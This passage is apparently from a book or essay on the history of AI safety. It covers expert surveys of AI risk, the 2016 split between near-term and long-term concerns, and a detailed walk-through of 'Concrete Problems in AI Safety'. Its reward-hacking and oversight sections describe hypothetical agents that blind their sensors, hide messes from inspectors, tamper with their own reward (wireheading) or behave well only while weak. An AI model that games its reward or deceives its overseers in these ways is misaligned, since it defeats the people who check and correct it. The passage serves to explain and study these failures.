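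Estimates of danger may be just as unreliable. When a form offers five outcomes and asks for probabilities that add up to 100, a respondent may put a small round number next to "extremely bad" just because the form requires an answer. AI Impacts conceded that the 5 percent figure from 2016 "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities". To test this, it asked about extinction more directly in 2022 and 2023, using several wordings. The medians were all 5 or 10 percent, so the result does not depend on one wording. But all of these questions asked for a percentage without giving examples of very unlikely events. Grace and colleagues' later report cites an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of some rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers than the public,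 but those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. Even so, the 5 percent figure is better read as "unlikely but not negligible" than as a measurement.

### Who did not answer

About four in five of the people Grace and colleagues contacted in 2016 did not reply. Of those who did, 48 percent wanted more safety research. Among everyone contacted, the share could have been anywhere from about 10 percent, if none of the people who didn't reply wanted more, to 89 percent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but the estimate depends heavily on whether the people who replied were typical.

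Grace and colleagues used public records to compare their survey's respondents with a random sample of people who had not replied. The respondents had on average about 2,700 citations and 9 years in the field, against 4,500 citations and 11 years for the others. In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were again less likely to take part, and people who worked in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The surveys therefore represent prominent researchers and company staff less well than they do junior academics.

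This probably did not affect the forecasts much, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected HLMI, and in 2023 seniority also had little effect on how likely they thought an extremely bad outcome was. A more serious possibility is that people's opinions influenced whether they replied. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving the subject out of the 2016 invitation and paying respondents. Only 8 percent of that year's respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so people with a special interest in the subject did not dominate the sample.

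The people who ran these surveys were not neutral. Bostrom ran the first, Etzioni ran his to refute it, and the funders of the 2016 survey included Bostrom's institute and the Future of Life Institute. Nobody who doubted the danger has run a comparable survey that asked about it. Respondents to the 2016 survey had worked in the field for a median of only six years, so the typical respondent was much less experienced than LeCun, Brooks or Ng. Only Müller and Bostrom's survey asked highly prominent researchers as a group about bad outcomes, and only 29 of them responded.

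## The division between near-term and long-term concerns

Most of the researchers surveyed in 2016 agreed that Russell had described a real problem but thought other work deserved more effort. Governments and universities also had to choose where to direct effort, and people in the field described the choice as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Near-term concerns were harms from systems already in use or close to it, such as biased decisions and lost privacy, while long-term concerns were harms from much more capable systems that did not yet exist.

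### The White House events of 2016

In May 2016 the White House announced four public workshops on AI, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016). They covered law and governance (Seattle, 24 May), social good (Washington, 7 June), safety and control (Pittsburgh, 28 June), and social and economic effects (New York, 7 July). The New York event had "in the Near-Term" in its title. At that event, 100 experts discussed inequality, labor, ethics and healthcare, according to the AI Now Institute's *2016 Symposium*. Officials later counted a fifth workshop, at a summit for entrepreneurs in Palo Alto.

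Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched the four announced events. In *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), an interview with Dario Amodei and the risk researcher Seth Baum, Conn recalled that speakers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues, but kept bringing up control, transparency and bias when they described their research. Conn thought these issues would matter for advanced AI too.

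Etzioni opened the Seattle workshop by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with human-level AI later, and that people should concentrate on jobs and privacy. When someone in the audience questioned him, he predicted that as software grew more complex, "we will see more unexpected behavior". *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016) reports both remarks.

Conn worked for an organization that wanted more attention for long-term risk, and using the same word for two problems can hide a large difference between them. A parole board that cannot explain a computer's score and an engineer who cannot shut a machine down both have a problem of "control", but they need different help. Stephen Smith, who designs traffic lights that anticipate traffic, gave better evidence. His group forgot to account for pedestrians in an early version. Suppose such a program picks the timings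 that minimize W = Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the time that vehicle i spends waiting. W does not include pedestrians' waiting time, so keeping them at the curb indefinitely does not increase it. This is a very simple example of the incomplete objective that Russell warned about.

### What Stanford and the White House advised

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) convenes a panel of experts every five years. The first panel, whose seventeen members included Brooks and Etzioni, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016 (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). The panel reported "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had built machines with lasting goals of their own or was likely to do so soon, and that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

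Bostrom could have accepted the panel's view that the threat was not imminent. The panel also made the much stronger claim that superhuman machines are probably impossible, but it was contrasting real AI with films and may have meant only the rebellious robots. Its scope was also narrow, since the committee that appointed it had asked about life in a typical North American city up to 2030 and had left out military uses.

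The panel warned that if society met AI mainly with fear, the resulting mistakes could slow the technology or drive it underground, which would hold back work on making it safe. This argument is unusual for a skeptic because it treats safety work as valuable. In AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future*, the panel advised governments to hire people who understand AI, lawmakers to remove obstacles to research on fairness, security and privacy, and funders to pay for more study of AI's social effects. One obstacle was uncertainty over whether computer-fraud law allowed outsiders to take apart a company's system to examine it. Such inspection would be at least as useful for a very capable system.

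In October 2016, the White House's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council judged that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The best preparation, in its view, was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

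This argument can hold even if the fears are right. Let N(a) be the present harm that a policy a prevents, F(a) the later harm it prevents if the fears are justified, and p the probability that they are. A government should choose the policy with the highest N(a) + pF(a). If one policy is best on both counts, it is the right choice whatever the value of p, so officials do not have to settle the argument about superintelligence. In 2016 this was fairly plausible, since hiring experts and testing software would help in either case. The argument fails for any measure that has disadvantages now and helps only if the fears are right, such as forbidding companies to train systems above some level of ability, because the choice then depends almost entirely on p.

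The council was also more confident about timing than its evidence allowed. It endorsed a "consensus" that human-level AI was at least decades away, but a footnote gave expert estimates ranging from 14 years (2030) to centuries. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin objected to the council's tone in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). He mocked the comparison of AI's promise to that of mobile computing and suspected that officials had chosen it to avoid alarming the public.

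President Obama told *Wired* that month that he had directed his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. If general intelligence began to appear over three to five decades, he said, later generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out". MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes his remarks along with some of the 161 replies to a White House request for comments. Several were dismissive. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

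The AAAI's reply to the White House fits neither the near-term nor the long-term label. The association said that most AI researchers were skeptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it, but it also called safety research urgent and proposed a new discipline of AI safety engineering. It suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, such as high-speed financial trading, so that people could keep oversight. Bostrom's institute recommended four "shovel ready" topics, including scalable oversight and reward hacking, that a skeptic could study without sharing Bostrom's reasons.

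### The case for the division

A government that spends money and officials' time on a remote danger cannot spend them on a present one. Present harms also have identifiable victims. The council cited an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which presented evidence that a commercial program used by some judges produced racially biased risk scores. A defendant kept in jail because of such a score has a claim to public attention that a hypothetical person in 2070 may not have.

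Present harms are also easier to study. Researchers can compare last year's risk scores with what the defendants later did, and change the program if the scores were wrong. They can't yet check a forecast of what a superintelligence would do in 2060. Amodei told Baum that this was why he preferred problems researchers could attack empirically, although he thought extreme scenarios might eventually arise.

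The argument from limited resources depends on one concern taking attention from the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. This is good evidence about public opinion, but research budgets and legislative calendars are different because money or time spent on one subject is unavailable for another.

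Predictions about the next few years are easier to check, but this advantage is smaller than it looks because they are often wrong as well. The Stanford panel wrote that each application of AI typically required years of specialized research and its own careful construction, which was a good description of AI in 2016. By 2023, seven years before the panel's target date, companies were selling single models that could write essays, translate and program.

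### The case against it

Muehlhauser had argued that AI safety work takes so long that it has to begin before anyone can see the need for it. If the work takes L years and people wait d years to start, it will finish too late if high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives in fewer than L + d years. The 2016 survey's combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI within 45 years. On that forecast, a 20-year research program that began 25 years after the survey would have an even chance of finishing too late. The program's length and delay are only illustrative, but the example shows that "decades away" can be a reason to start soon.

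The other objection is that weak and strong systems can fail for the same reasons. The council wrote that fairness and safety are technically related because both involve preventing unintended behavior. It borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a website's program for detecting false names learns that a first name nobody else has is probably invented. Suppose the site has 99,000 users from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority with different first names, and each name belongs to one in a thousand members of its group. Each majority name then has 99 holders, while each minority name has one. The program flags real people in the minority as fakes, even though its designers had no prejudice and its data represented the population correctly, because they asked only that it be accurate on average.

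The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich gave Conn an example of bias that comes from the data. Police record crime mostly where they patrol. The number of recorded crimes in a district is roughly the true crime rate multiplied by the patrol effort, so an analyst who knows the patrol effort can divide by it to estimate the true rate. This is impossible in a district that nobody patrols, because there are no records to correct. Dietterich said that researchers could correct for bias when the data varied enough, but not when the bias was extreme. People who supervise a very capable system would have a similar gap in their data if they could check its work only on easy tasks.

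However, failures with the same cause may need different remedies. At the Pittsburgh workshop, Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended that developers list the bad outcomes they could think of and test for each one. That is sensible for a photo program, but it would be much less reliable for a system that could find harmful plans its testers had not imagined, or that behaved well only while it was weak, as in Bostrom's "treacherous turn". The case against separating near-term and long-term concerns is therefore strong for research into why systems fail, but weaker for particular fixes.

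### Four questions behind two labels

People used "near-term" and "long-term" to classify harms in four different ways: by when they occur, how capable the system is, how certain they are, and who bears them. A biased photo classifier, a self-driving car crash and the loss of control of a superhuman system each combine these four features differently.

| | Biased classifier | Self-driving car crash | Loss of control of a superhuman system |
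|---|---|---|---|
| When does the harm come? | Already happening in 2016 | Beginning in 2016, with more expected as the cars spread | Unknown; most forecasts in 2016 said decades |
| How capable is the system? | Narrow and often mistaken | Good at one difficult task | Better than people at nearly everything |
| How certain is the harm? | Documented, though its extent is disputed | Some crashes are certain; the rate is not | Disputed; most researchers thought it unlikely |
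| Who bears it? | Mostly groups that the data or the design served badly | Passengers and anyone else on the road | Potentially everyone, including later generations |

The classifier in the table is a real photo-captioning program that labeled some dark-skinned people as gorillas, even though it had been accurate on a high percentage of photos in tests. On every row, the classifier's entries are near-term and the superhuman system's are long-term, which is probably why two labels seemed to be enough. The car is harder to label. Its technology was still immature in 2016, but engineers could already measure its failures, and the victims might be people who had never agreed to ride in one.

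Other cases separate the questions further. A crude program that mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles could start a nuclear war tomorrow. That harm would be near in time and come from a weak system, but it is very uncertain and would fall on everybody. Mass unemployment, which Ng offered as the nearer problem, was still a forecast in 2016. A concern can also become more certain while keeping the label "near-term". The second Stanford panel observed in *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues, 2021) that many concerns were "no longer hypothetical", so some of the near-term harms of 2016 had been partly speculative too.

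The distinction matters because the skeptics had different objections. Etzioni argued that there was ample time, Hagemann complained that nobody had quantified the risk, and those who put people wronged by existing systems first were concerned with who bears the harm. If human-level AI turned out to be five years away, Etzioni would have to change his advice, but Hagemann could still ask for the numbers, and the advocates for present victims might not change their position at all.

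### Attempts to redraw the line

Baum had already suggested in the 2016 interview that the two groups differed less than they seemed to, since both cared about the effects of their work. He thought a bigger obstacle might be researchers who ignored such questions. He recalled that when he raised social issues as an engineer, his colleagues would say that was nice and tell him to get back to work. Amodei answered that research depends on specialization, and that he did not mind if much of the field left the subject to others, as long as enough people worked on it.

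In *Reconciliation between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He argued that it was more useful to distinguish "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, from "intellectualists", who pursue it for its intellectual interest. Societalists on both sides, he proposed, could promote better norms among researchers, technical work that makes any AI more beneficial, and policies that cover both near-term and long-term AI. He thought it would often be better to emphasize near-term AI, because researchers and officials cared more about it. This is shrewd politics, but a problem that appears only in very capable systems has no near-term version to emphasize, and so might get no attention.

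Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University called the divide a mistake in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019). They wanted more attention to the connections between the two, such as how present decisions shape later technology. The first Stanford panel had similarly written that near-term design and policy choices would probably have long-lasting effects.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) separated four dimensions that the two labels combine: the capabilities of the systems, and how far off, how certain, and how extreme their impacts are. They suggested that researchers describe their priorities in these terms. The first three dimensions match rows in the table above, but extremity is different from who bears the harm. A biased hiring program might do little total harm and still be a serious injustice, because the harm falls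 on the same people each time.

These proposals did not end the dispute. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues who had earlier written a paper with them on the dangers of language models replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks rather than harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers. Both sides wanted regulation but disagreed about whom it should protect first.

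By 2025 official assessments had begun to treat the two kinds of concern together. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by nearly a hundred experts with the backing of some thirty countries, lists both bias and loss of control under risks from malfunctions. Some of the organizations have also broadened their focus. The Future of Life Institute, which began with threats to human survival, announced in March 2026 that it would work with Florida's state agencies on training for crisis counselors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

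The third Stanford report appeared in November 2026 (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) sums up the report's finding as a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance", with examples from synthetic media to battlefield targeting, a subject the first panel had left out. Capability no longer separates near-term from long-term concerns as it did in 2016, when biased classifiers existed and dangerous general systems did not. The same general-purpose model can now screen job applicants and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Disagreement continues about how likely a catastrophe is and whose protection should come first, and it does not depend on the two kinds of harm coming from different systems.

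## What the 2016 paper proposed

Amodei and colleagues looked for research that would help with both near-term and long-term concerns, and that a machine-learning researcher could start on immediately. They did not argue about which concerns should come first.

### Between two literatures

Dario Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu, where Ng was chief scientist, and then at Google. In the interview that Conn published, he recalled that recognizers trained on clean recordings of unaccented American speech did terribly when the speaker had an accent or the room was noisy. He became more concerned when he took up reinforcement learning. Google had just announced that it was using AI to control the power in its data centers, where a mistake affects physical equipment.

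Amodei found a fair amount of earlier work on such failures, but it was scattered across largely unconnected parts of the literature. Much of it concerned a single application or predated the recent advances in deep learning. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he preferred to study systems that people were already building or might build within a few years. He saw a "middle space" between the earlier research and their writing, and wrote the paper with five others to fill it.

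Two of them had already written about the subject informally. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt (2015) asked whether AI deserved as much care as a bridge, or more. He thought machine learning did not yet meet even the standard for bridges, because its models were opaque and fragile. As an example of fragility, he cited a program that picked out names in text with 92 percent accuracy on one collection of documents but 58 percent on another that looked much the same.

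Steinhardt tentatively thought that very capable AI would also need extra precautions, partly because machines can acquire knowledge much more easily than values. A system that has learned a false fact will make wrong predictions and can detect them, but one that has learned the wrong values may never encounter evidence of the error. He also wrote openly about global catastrophe, and doubted that people would keep direct influence over their future once AI could outperform them at everything, unless they took specific measures.

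Paul Christiano was writing a series of essays on what he called AI control, supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists about forty of them. In *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, he asked whether someone with a good algorithm for an existing kind of reinforcement learning, in which the learner receives one reward at the end of each attempt, could use it to build an AI that was both safe and useful. He noted that one can pose the same problem for a system at any level of ability. So a researcher could work on it without first deciding whether superintelligence was possible.

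Amodei and colleagues also cited a paper that Etzioni had co-written, *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994). Weld and Etzioni took Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, and asked how a program could obey it when nobody had defined "harm" in terms the program could use. In one of their examples, a robot told to fill a pothole repairs the road but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a program told to free some disk space deletes irreplaceable files.

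Their partial solution was to give the program two kinds of rules. A "dont-disturb" rule names a condition the program may never make false, even to carry out an order. A "restore" rule names a condition it may make false while working but should make true again afterward, unless that conflicts with the order. Before the program adds a step to its plan, it checks the step's effects against every dont-disturb rule. Suppose one rule is that each file must be either on the disk or on a backup tape. Deleting a file that is not on tape would break this rule, so the program must copy the file first or find another way to free the space. If there is no other way, it refuses the order.

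The check takes little computing time, but it requires strong assumptions. The program must know everything relevant about its surroundings, its actions must have fully predictable effects, and nothing except the program may change those surroundings. Somebody also has to write each rule in advance. Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right way to define harm, and they called on other researchers to work on the question. Twenty-two years later, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" took up the question for systems that learn, and explored ways to avoid damage that nobody had thought to list.

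### Accidents sorted by cause

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from the poor design of a real-world AI system. The designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system did something harmful and unexpected. The definition excludes deliberate misuse. They name privacy, fairness, security and economic effects as related subjects that also deserve work.

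They sort accidents by where the design process went wrong:

| What went wrong | Would better learning fix it? | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| The designer wrote down the wrong objective | No, the system would only pursue the wrong objective more effectively | Side effects, reward hacking |
| The designer can judge results correctly but cannot afford to do so often | Partly, if the system learns more from each check | Scalable oversight |
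| The objective is right, but the system has learned too little or from poor data | Yes, but harm can happen before the learning is complete | Safe exploration, distributional shift |

Sorting accidents by cause helps because the remedies differ. If a robot breaks vases because its score doesn't penalize the damage, more practice will make it break them faster. Practice with glass may be all it needs, though, if it breaks them because it has never seen glass.

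Amodei and his co-authors expected more accidents because reinforcement learning was becoming more useful, systems were working in more complicated surroundings, and people were giving them more direct control. A program that runs an industrial process, for example, can do damage that nobody can correct.

The announcements accompanying the paper presented it as preparation for the future. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". OpenAI's *Concrete AI Safety Problems* (2016) acknowledged that many machine-learning researchers had wondered "just how much safety research can be done today", and said that some of the problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, the company's collection of test environments for reinforcement learning.

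The paper illustrates all five problems with a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office.

### Side effects

Suppose the robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase is in the way. The robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for each step.

| | Steps | Score with no penalty | Score with a 3-point penalty for breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 − 3 = 2 |
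| Around the vase | 7 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 10 − 7 = 3 |

Without a penalty, the robot breaks the vase to save two steps. Any penalty above 2 points reverses the choice, but the designer has to think of the vase to add one, and an office also contains electrical sockets, walls and many other things the robot could damage. An objective that covers only the box is incomplete in the way Russell described, so the robot may do serious damage for even a tiny gain in speed.

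Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest a general penalty for disturbing the surroundings, which they call an impact regularizer. In its simplest form, the robot maximizes

R − λd(sₜ, s₀)

where R is its reward for the task, s₀ is the state of the room at the start, sₜ is the present state, d measures how different the two are, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Moving the box also changes the room, but by the same amount on either path.

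This goes wrong when anyone else is in the room. Suppose the robot loses 3 points for each object out of place, and a worker picks up her mug to drink from it. If the robot can put the mug back in 2 steps, it loses 2 points instead of 3, so its best plan is to take the mug away from her. For the same reason, it would try to stop a plant from growing. Weld and Etzioni also measured change from the starting state, but this was safe because they assumed that only their program changed anything.

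A better comparison is with the future in which the robot does nothing. The worker drinks her coffee in that future as well, so the mug no longer counts against the robot. But "nothing" is hard to define. If the robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box, the box may fall on someone's foot. The penalty would then count the injury as the normal outcome and a safe delivery as a disturbance. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the robot's plan with a cautious routine known to be safe, although this works only where such a routine exists.

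The measure of change, d, also matters. A spinning fan changes constantly if d compares the positions of its blades, but not if d records only whether the fan is on. Under the first measure, a robot designed to limit change could end up switching off fans.

Another idea is to penalize the robot for being in a position to do damage. People might prefer that it not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if its plan does not involve spilling any. One existing measure of this kind is "empowerment", the largest amount of information that the robot's choice of actions can pass on to the future state of its surroundings:

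E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the robot's possible actions, S is the resulting state, and I is the information, in bits, that each gives about the other. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing actions. A robot in a locked room has little empowerment, and having the key would give it more.

Empowerment measures how precisely the robot can control things rather than how much its actions matter. A button that cuts off electricity to a million houses counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. If the robot can make any of 1,024 beeps and someone writes them down, that counts for 10 bits, though nothing important depends on them. A simple penalty on empowerment could even lead the robot to smash the vase now in order to remove the option of breaking it later.

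The paper proposes testing such ideas in a simulated room where an agent has to move a block among many vases. The goal stays the same, but the vases are in new places on each attempt, so the agent cannot memorize a safe path. The experiment would show whether the agent learns to avoid the vases without being explicitly told to. If it does, researchers could try more realistic surroundings and then entirely new tasks.

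### Reward hacking

With reward hacking, a system may score well without doing its job at all, whereas the robot that breaks a vase still delivers the box. If a cleaning robot earns points for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes, cover the messes with something opaque, or hide from people who might point out new ones. If it earns points for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes, like Russell's vacuum cleaner.

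This had already happened in simple systems. Amodei and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used a search procedure modeled on evolution to design a circuit that would keep time. The procedure instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

The paper lists six sources of reward hacking:

1. The system cannot see everything that matters. A designer wants a clean office but can only reward what the robot's camera shows, and the robot controls the camera.
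2. Complicated systems have more bugs. The more complex a program is, and the more strategies are open to it, the likelier it is that one of them exploits an error in the reward.
3. Some rewards depend on abstract ideas. If a neural network has to judge whether a room is "tidy", there may be strange inputs that it rates as extremely tidy by mistake.
4. A good indicator can stop being one when a system optimizes it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A robot that cleans more may normally use more bleach, but if its designer rewards it for using bleach, it can pour the bottle down the drain.
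5. A measure can feed on itself. If a website prints its most popular advertisements in larger type, more people click on them, and a brief burst of popularity can become permanent.
6. The reward is part of the physical world. Some sensor or chip has to calculate it, and a system that can act broadly enough could tamper with that device. Researchers call this "wireheading".

Amodei and his co-authors argue that bad objectives have general causes, rather than being one designer's mistake. Even a careful designer, for instance, has to reward what a camera can see when there is nothing else to reward. They expect fixing bad objectives after the fact to work less well for systems that act over long periods, partly because a system that has found an easy way to score highly is unlikely to stop using it.

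One of the simplest defenses is to cap the reward, which removes the incentive to gamble on an unlikely but enormous one. A cap doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes, because that earns only the ordinary reward for a clean room. Designers could also score the robot on the lowest of several measures of success, but this helps only if the measures don't all fail together. If a camera and a dust sensor both point at the same patch of floor, the robot can satisfy both by cleaning that patch and ignoring the rest.

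A more ambitious idea is to replace the fixed reward with a second learning system that acts as a checker. It would search for situations that the first system rates highly but a person would rate poorly, and correct the reward accordingly. But the checker has to be more capable than the system it checks, at least in the ways that matter. If people can build a checker like that and trust it, they have already solved much of the problem.

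"Concrete Problems" also proposes a method to prevent wireheading, in which a system replaces its own reward. Once that has happened, designers can no longer influence the system through rewards. Before then, they can reward it based on the future it is planning rather than its present state, and penalize any plan that includes replacing the reward. The paper compares this to a person who would enjoy an addictive drug after taking it but does not want to become an addict. The method requires the designers to recognize tampering in a plan.

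Amodei and colleagues propose experiments based on the "delusion box", a theoretical device that lets an agent alter what it perceives so that it appears to be doing well. Researchers could attach one to almost any simulation, but a better test would use worlds where such opportunities arise naturally. In a detailed physics simulation, for example, an agent could bend the light around it. A successful agent would keep working on the real task in many such worlds.

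### Scalable oversight

The right objective for the cleaning robot might be how happy its user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that after every cleaning. The designer has to use quicker signs, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether there is visible dirt, and these can be misleading.

In the paper's example, the robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep a lost cellphone. It could ask everyone in the office about every object, but that would save them little work. In the interview with Baum, Amodei gave the subtler example of a concert ticket, which is trash if the concert was yesterday but may be the most valuable thing on the desk if the concert is tomorrow.

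Amodei and colleagues suggest studying this as "semi-supervised reinforcement learning". The system sees its reward for only a small share of its attempts, but researchers judge it on all of them. If a person inspects 100 of 1,000 cleanings, an ordinary system would learn only from those 100. A better one would use the inspections to learn what predicts a good result, then predict the results of the other 900 and learn from those too. It might learn that asking a person "is the room clean?" is nearly as good as an inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt is nearly as good as asking.

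The system could also choose which attempts a person should inspect. Christiano had proposed this in *Efficient feedback*, where he noted that spending human effort on the most informative cases was already a standard research problem.

"Concrete Problems" argues that such a system would have a reason to be open with its user. Hiding a mess under the rug might please the user for now, but it would make the user's reaction a worse predictor of the careful inspection's result, which determines the real reward. This is true only if the inspector looks under the rug. If the inspection misses the mess, the robot will be rewarded as much for hiding it as for cleaning it up, and learning to predict the result better will only teach it to hide messes.

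The paper mostly treats oversight as a problem of limited time, and assumes that a person with enough time could judge the work correctly. Christiano was also interested in the harder case where no amount of time is enough. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth*, he believed that researchers must learn to measure how well machines do what people want even after the machines surpass human intelligence. Saving people's time is useful for that, but it doesn't help if they can't understand the work they are judging.

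Another approach in the paper is organized like a company. A top-level system gives broad instructions to lower-level systems, which can delegate in turn, and rewards them for completing their parts. The person overseeing the top-level system has to judge only a few large results, while the lower-level systems get frequent feedback. But the paper notes in a footnote that a lower-level system may hack the reward from the system above it. If that happens, delegation has moved the problem of a wrong objective into the machine, where people may find it harder to notice.

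In the first, very simple experiment, a program would learn to balance a pole on a moving cart while seeing its reward in only a random 10 percent of its attempts. Researchers would test whether it learns nearly as fast as it would with a reward every time. The next experiments would use Atari games, where the program could learn that the number on the screen predicts the score, or ask how many points it got when an enemy ship blew up. Researchers could also add a way for the program to alter the number on the screen without changing the real score, so that the game also tests for reward hacking.

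### Safe exploration

A reinforcement learning system has to try actions whose results it does not know, or it might never find a better way to do its job. In a video game, the worst result is a lower score. The cleaning robot should try new ways to mop, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

Many systems explore by occasionally choosing an action at random. Suppose the robot does this on 1 percent of its steps, and one of its 100 possible actions is disastrous. The chance of disaster is then 1 in 10,000 on any step, but over 10,000 steps it is

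1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The robot can only learn that the action is bad by taking it. More systematic exploration could do even more harm, because consistently following a bad plan may lead the robot further into danger than a single random mistake would.

Engineers usually deal with this by programming in safeguards against specific dangers. They might program a robot helicopter to override its learned behavior and gain altitude whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when there are few dangers and the engineers know them all. Listing everything that could go wrong in running a power grid would be much harder.

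Amodei and colleagues consider exploration the most studied of their five problems, and describe several general methods. One is to let the system experiment freely wherever a trusted backup program could still rescue it. A helicopter, for example, can dive as long as it has enough height left to pull out. This method requires a model of the surroundings good enough to predict which situations are recoverable. The robot with the wet mop has no such model of electrical outlets, and it could not recover partway through the mistake.

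The system could also practice in a simulation and act more cautiously in the real world. This prevents many accidents, but only those caused by things that somebody put into the simulation. A third possibility is to have a person approve risky actions, but there may be too many of them, or they may come too fast for anyone to judge. The system then has to recognize which actions are risky enough to ask about, and find something safe to do while it waits.

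"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes a set of simulated worlds containing very different traps, both physical and abstract, with enough of a pattern that a clever agent could predict them. The variety is meant to prevent an agent from passing by memorizing one kind of trap. The eventual goal is a single design that avoids catastrophe in all of the worlds, which is demanding because the agent must avoid each trap without first falling into it.

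### Distributional shift

A robot that learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals may use them in an office and ruin the carpet. If its training included no pets, it may try to wash one with soap. These errors are worst when the system is confident. A medical program can refer a patient to a doctor when its confidence is low, but if it is wrong with high confidence, nobody has a reason to check. Amodei told Baum that Google's photo-captioning program should have detected that a photo was unlike its training data and been more cautious about labeling it.

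Amodei and colleagues write p₀(x) for how common an input x is in training and p*(x) for how common it is in use. If both are known, there is a neat way to estimate how well the system will do in the new place. Each training example counts in proportion to p*(x)/p₀(x), a method called importance weighting. It works because

Σ p*(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p₀(x) [p*(x)/p₀(x)] ℓ(x)

where ℓ(x) is the system's error on x. The left side is its average error in use, and the right side is an average over the training data.

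Suppose 90 percent of the floors in training are concrete and 10 percent are carpet, while the office has the opposite mixture. The robot chooses the wrong cleaner on 2 percent of concrete floors and 30 percent of carpets, so its average error rate in training is 4.8 percent. To predict its error rate in the office, the designer counts each concrete floor one-ninth as much and each carpet nine times as much, which gives 27.2 percent. The designer can also retrain the robot with these weights, so that mistakes on carpets count more.

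The method becomes unreliable when the two places are very different. If only one training example in a thousand is a carpet, each carpet has a weight of 900. In a set of 10,000 examples, ten carpets make up nine-tenths of the estimate. A robot that errs on 30 percent of carpets could easily get one or five of those ten wrong by chance, so the designer might estimate its error rate on carpets as 10 percent or 50 percent. If the training set has no carpets, calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero, and no weighting can supply the missing information.

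Importance weighting also assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in both places, or p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x), where y is the right answer. Suppose the factory and office floors look identical to the camera, but strong cleaner damages only the office floor. The designer cannot discover this without some correct answers from the office, which are not available. "Concrete Problems" describes this as especially bad for safety because the method can fail without warning.

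Another approach is for the system to estimate its own error rate in the new setting, even if it cannot perform well there. It can sometimes do this without being given the correct answers. Suppose two programs answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on a share a² + (1 − a)² of the questions. If they agree 82 percent of the time and are better than chance, each must be right 90 percent of the time.

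This method also assumes that the programs' mistakes are unrelated. Two programs trained on the same factory photographs may make the same mistake about carpets, and they would then agree with each other. Training on many different datasets makes this less likely, and Amodei had found that it helped with speech recognition. But it is still important to test the system on data unlike any of those datasets.

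The proposed experiment again uses speech recognition. Researchers would train a good recognizer on a standard set of recordings and then test it on noisy and accented speech. The recognizer could transcribe this speech poorly as long as its confidence matched its accuracy, so that about 70 percent of the words it gave 70 percent confidence were correct. Amodei and colleagues note that recognizers of the time were usually overconfident in such tests, and that fixing this would have practical value even for people with no interest in AI safety.

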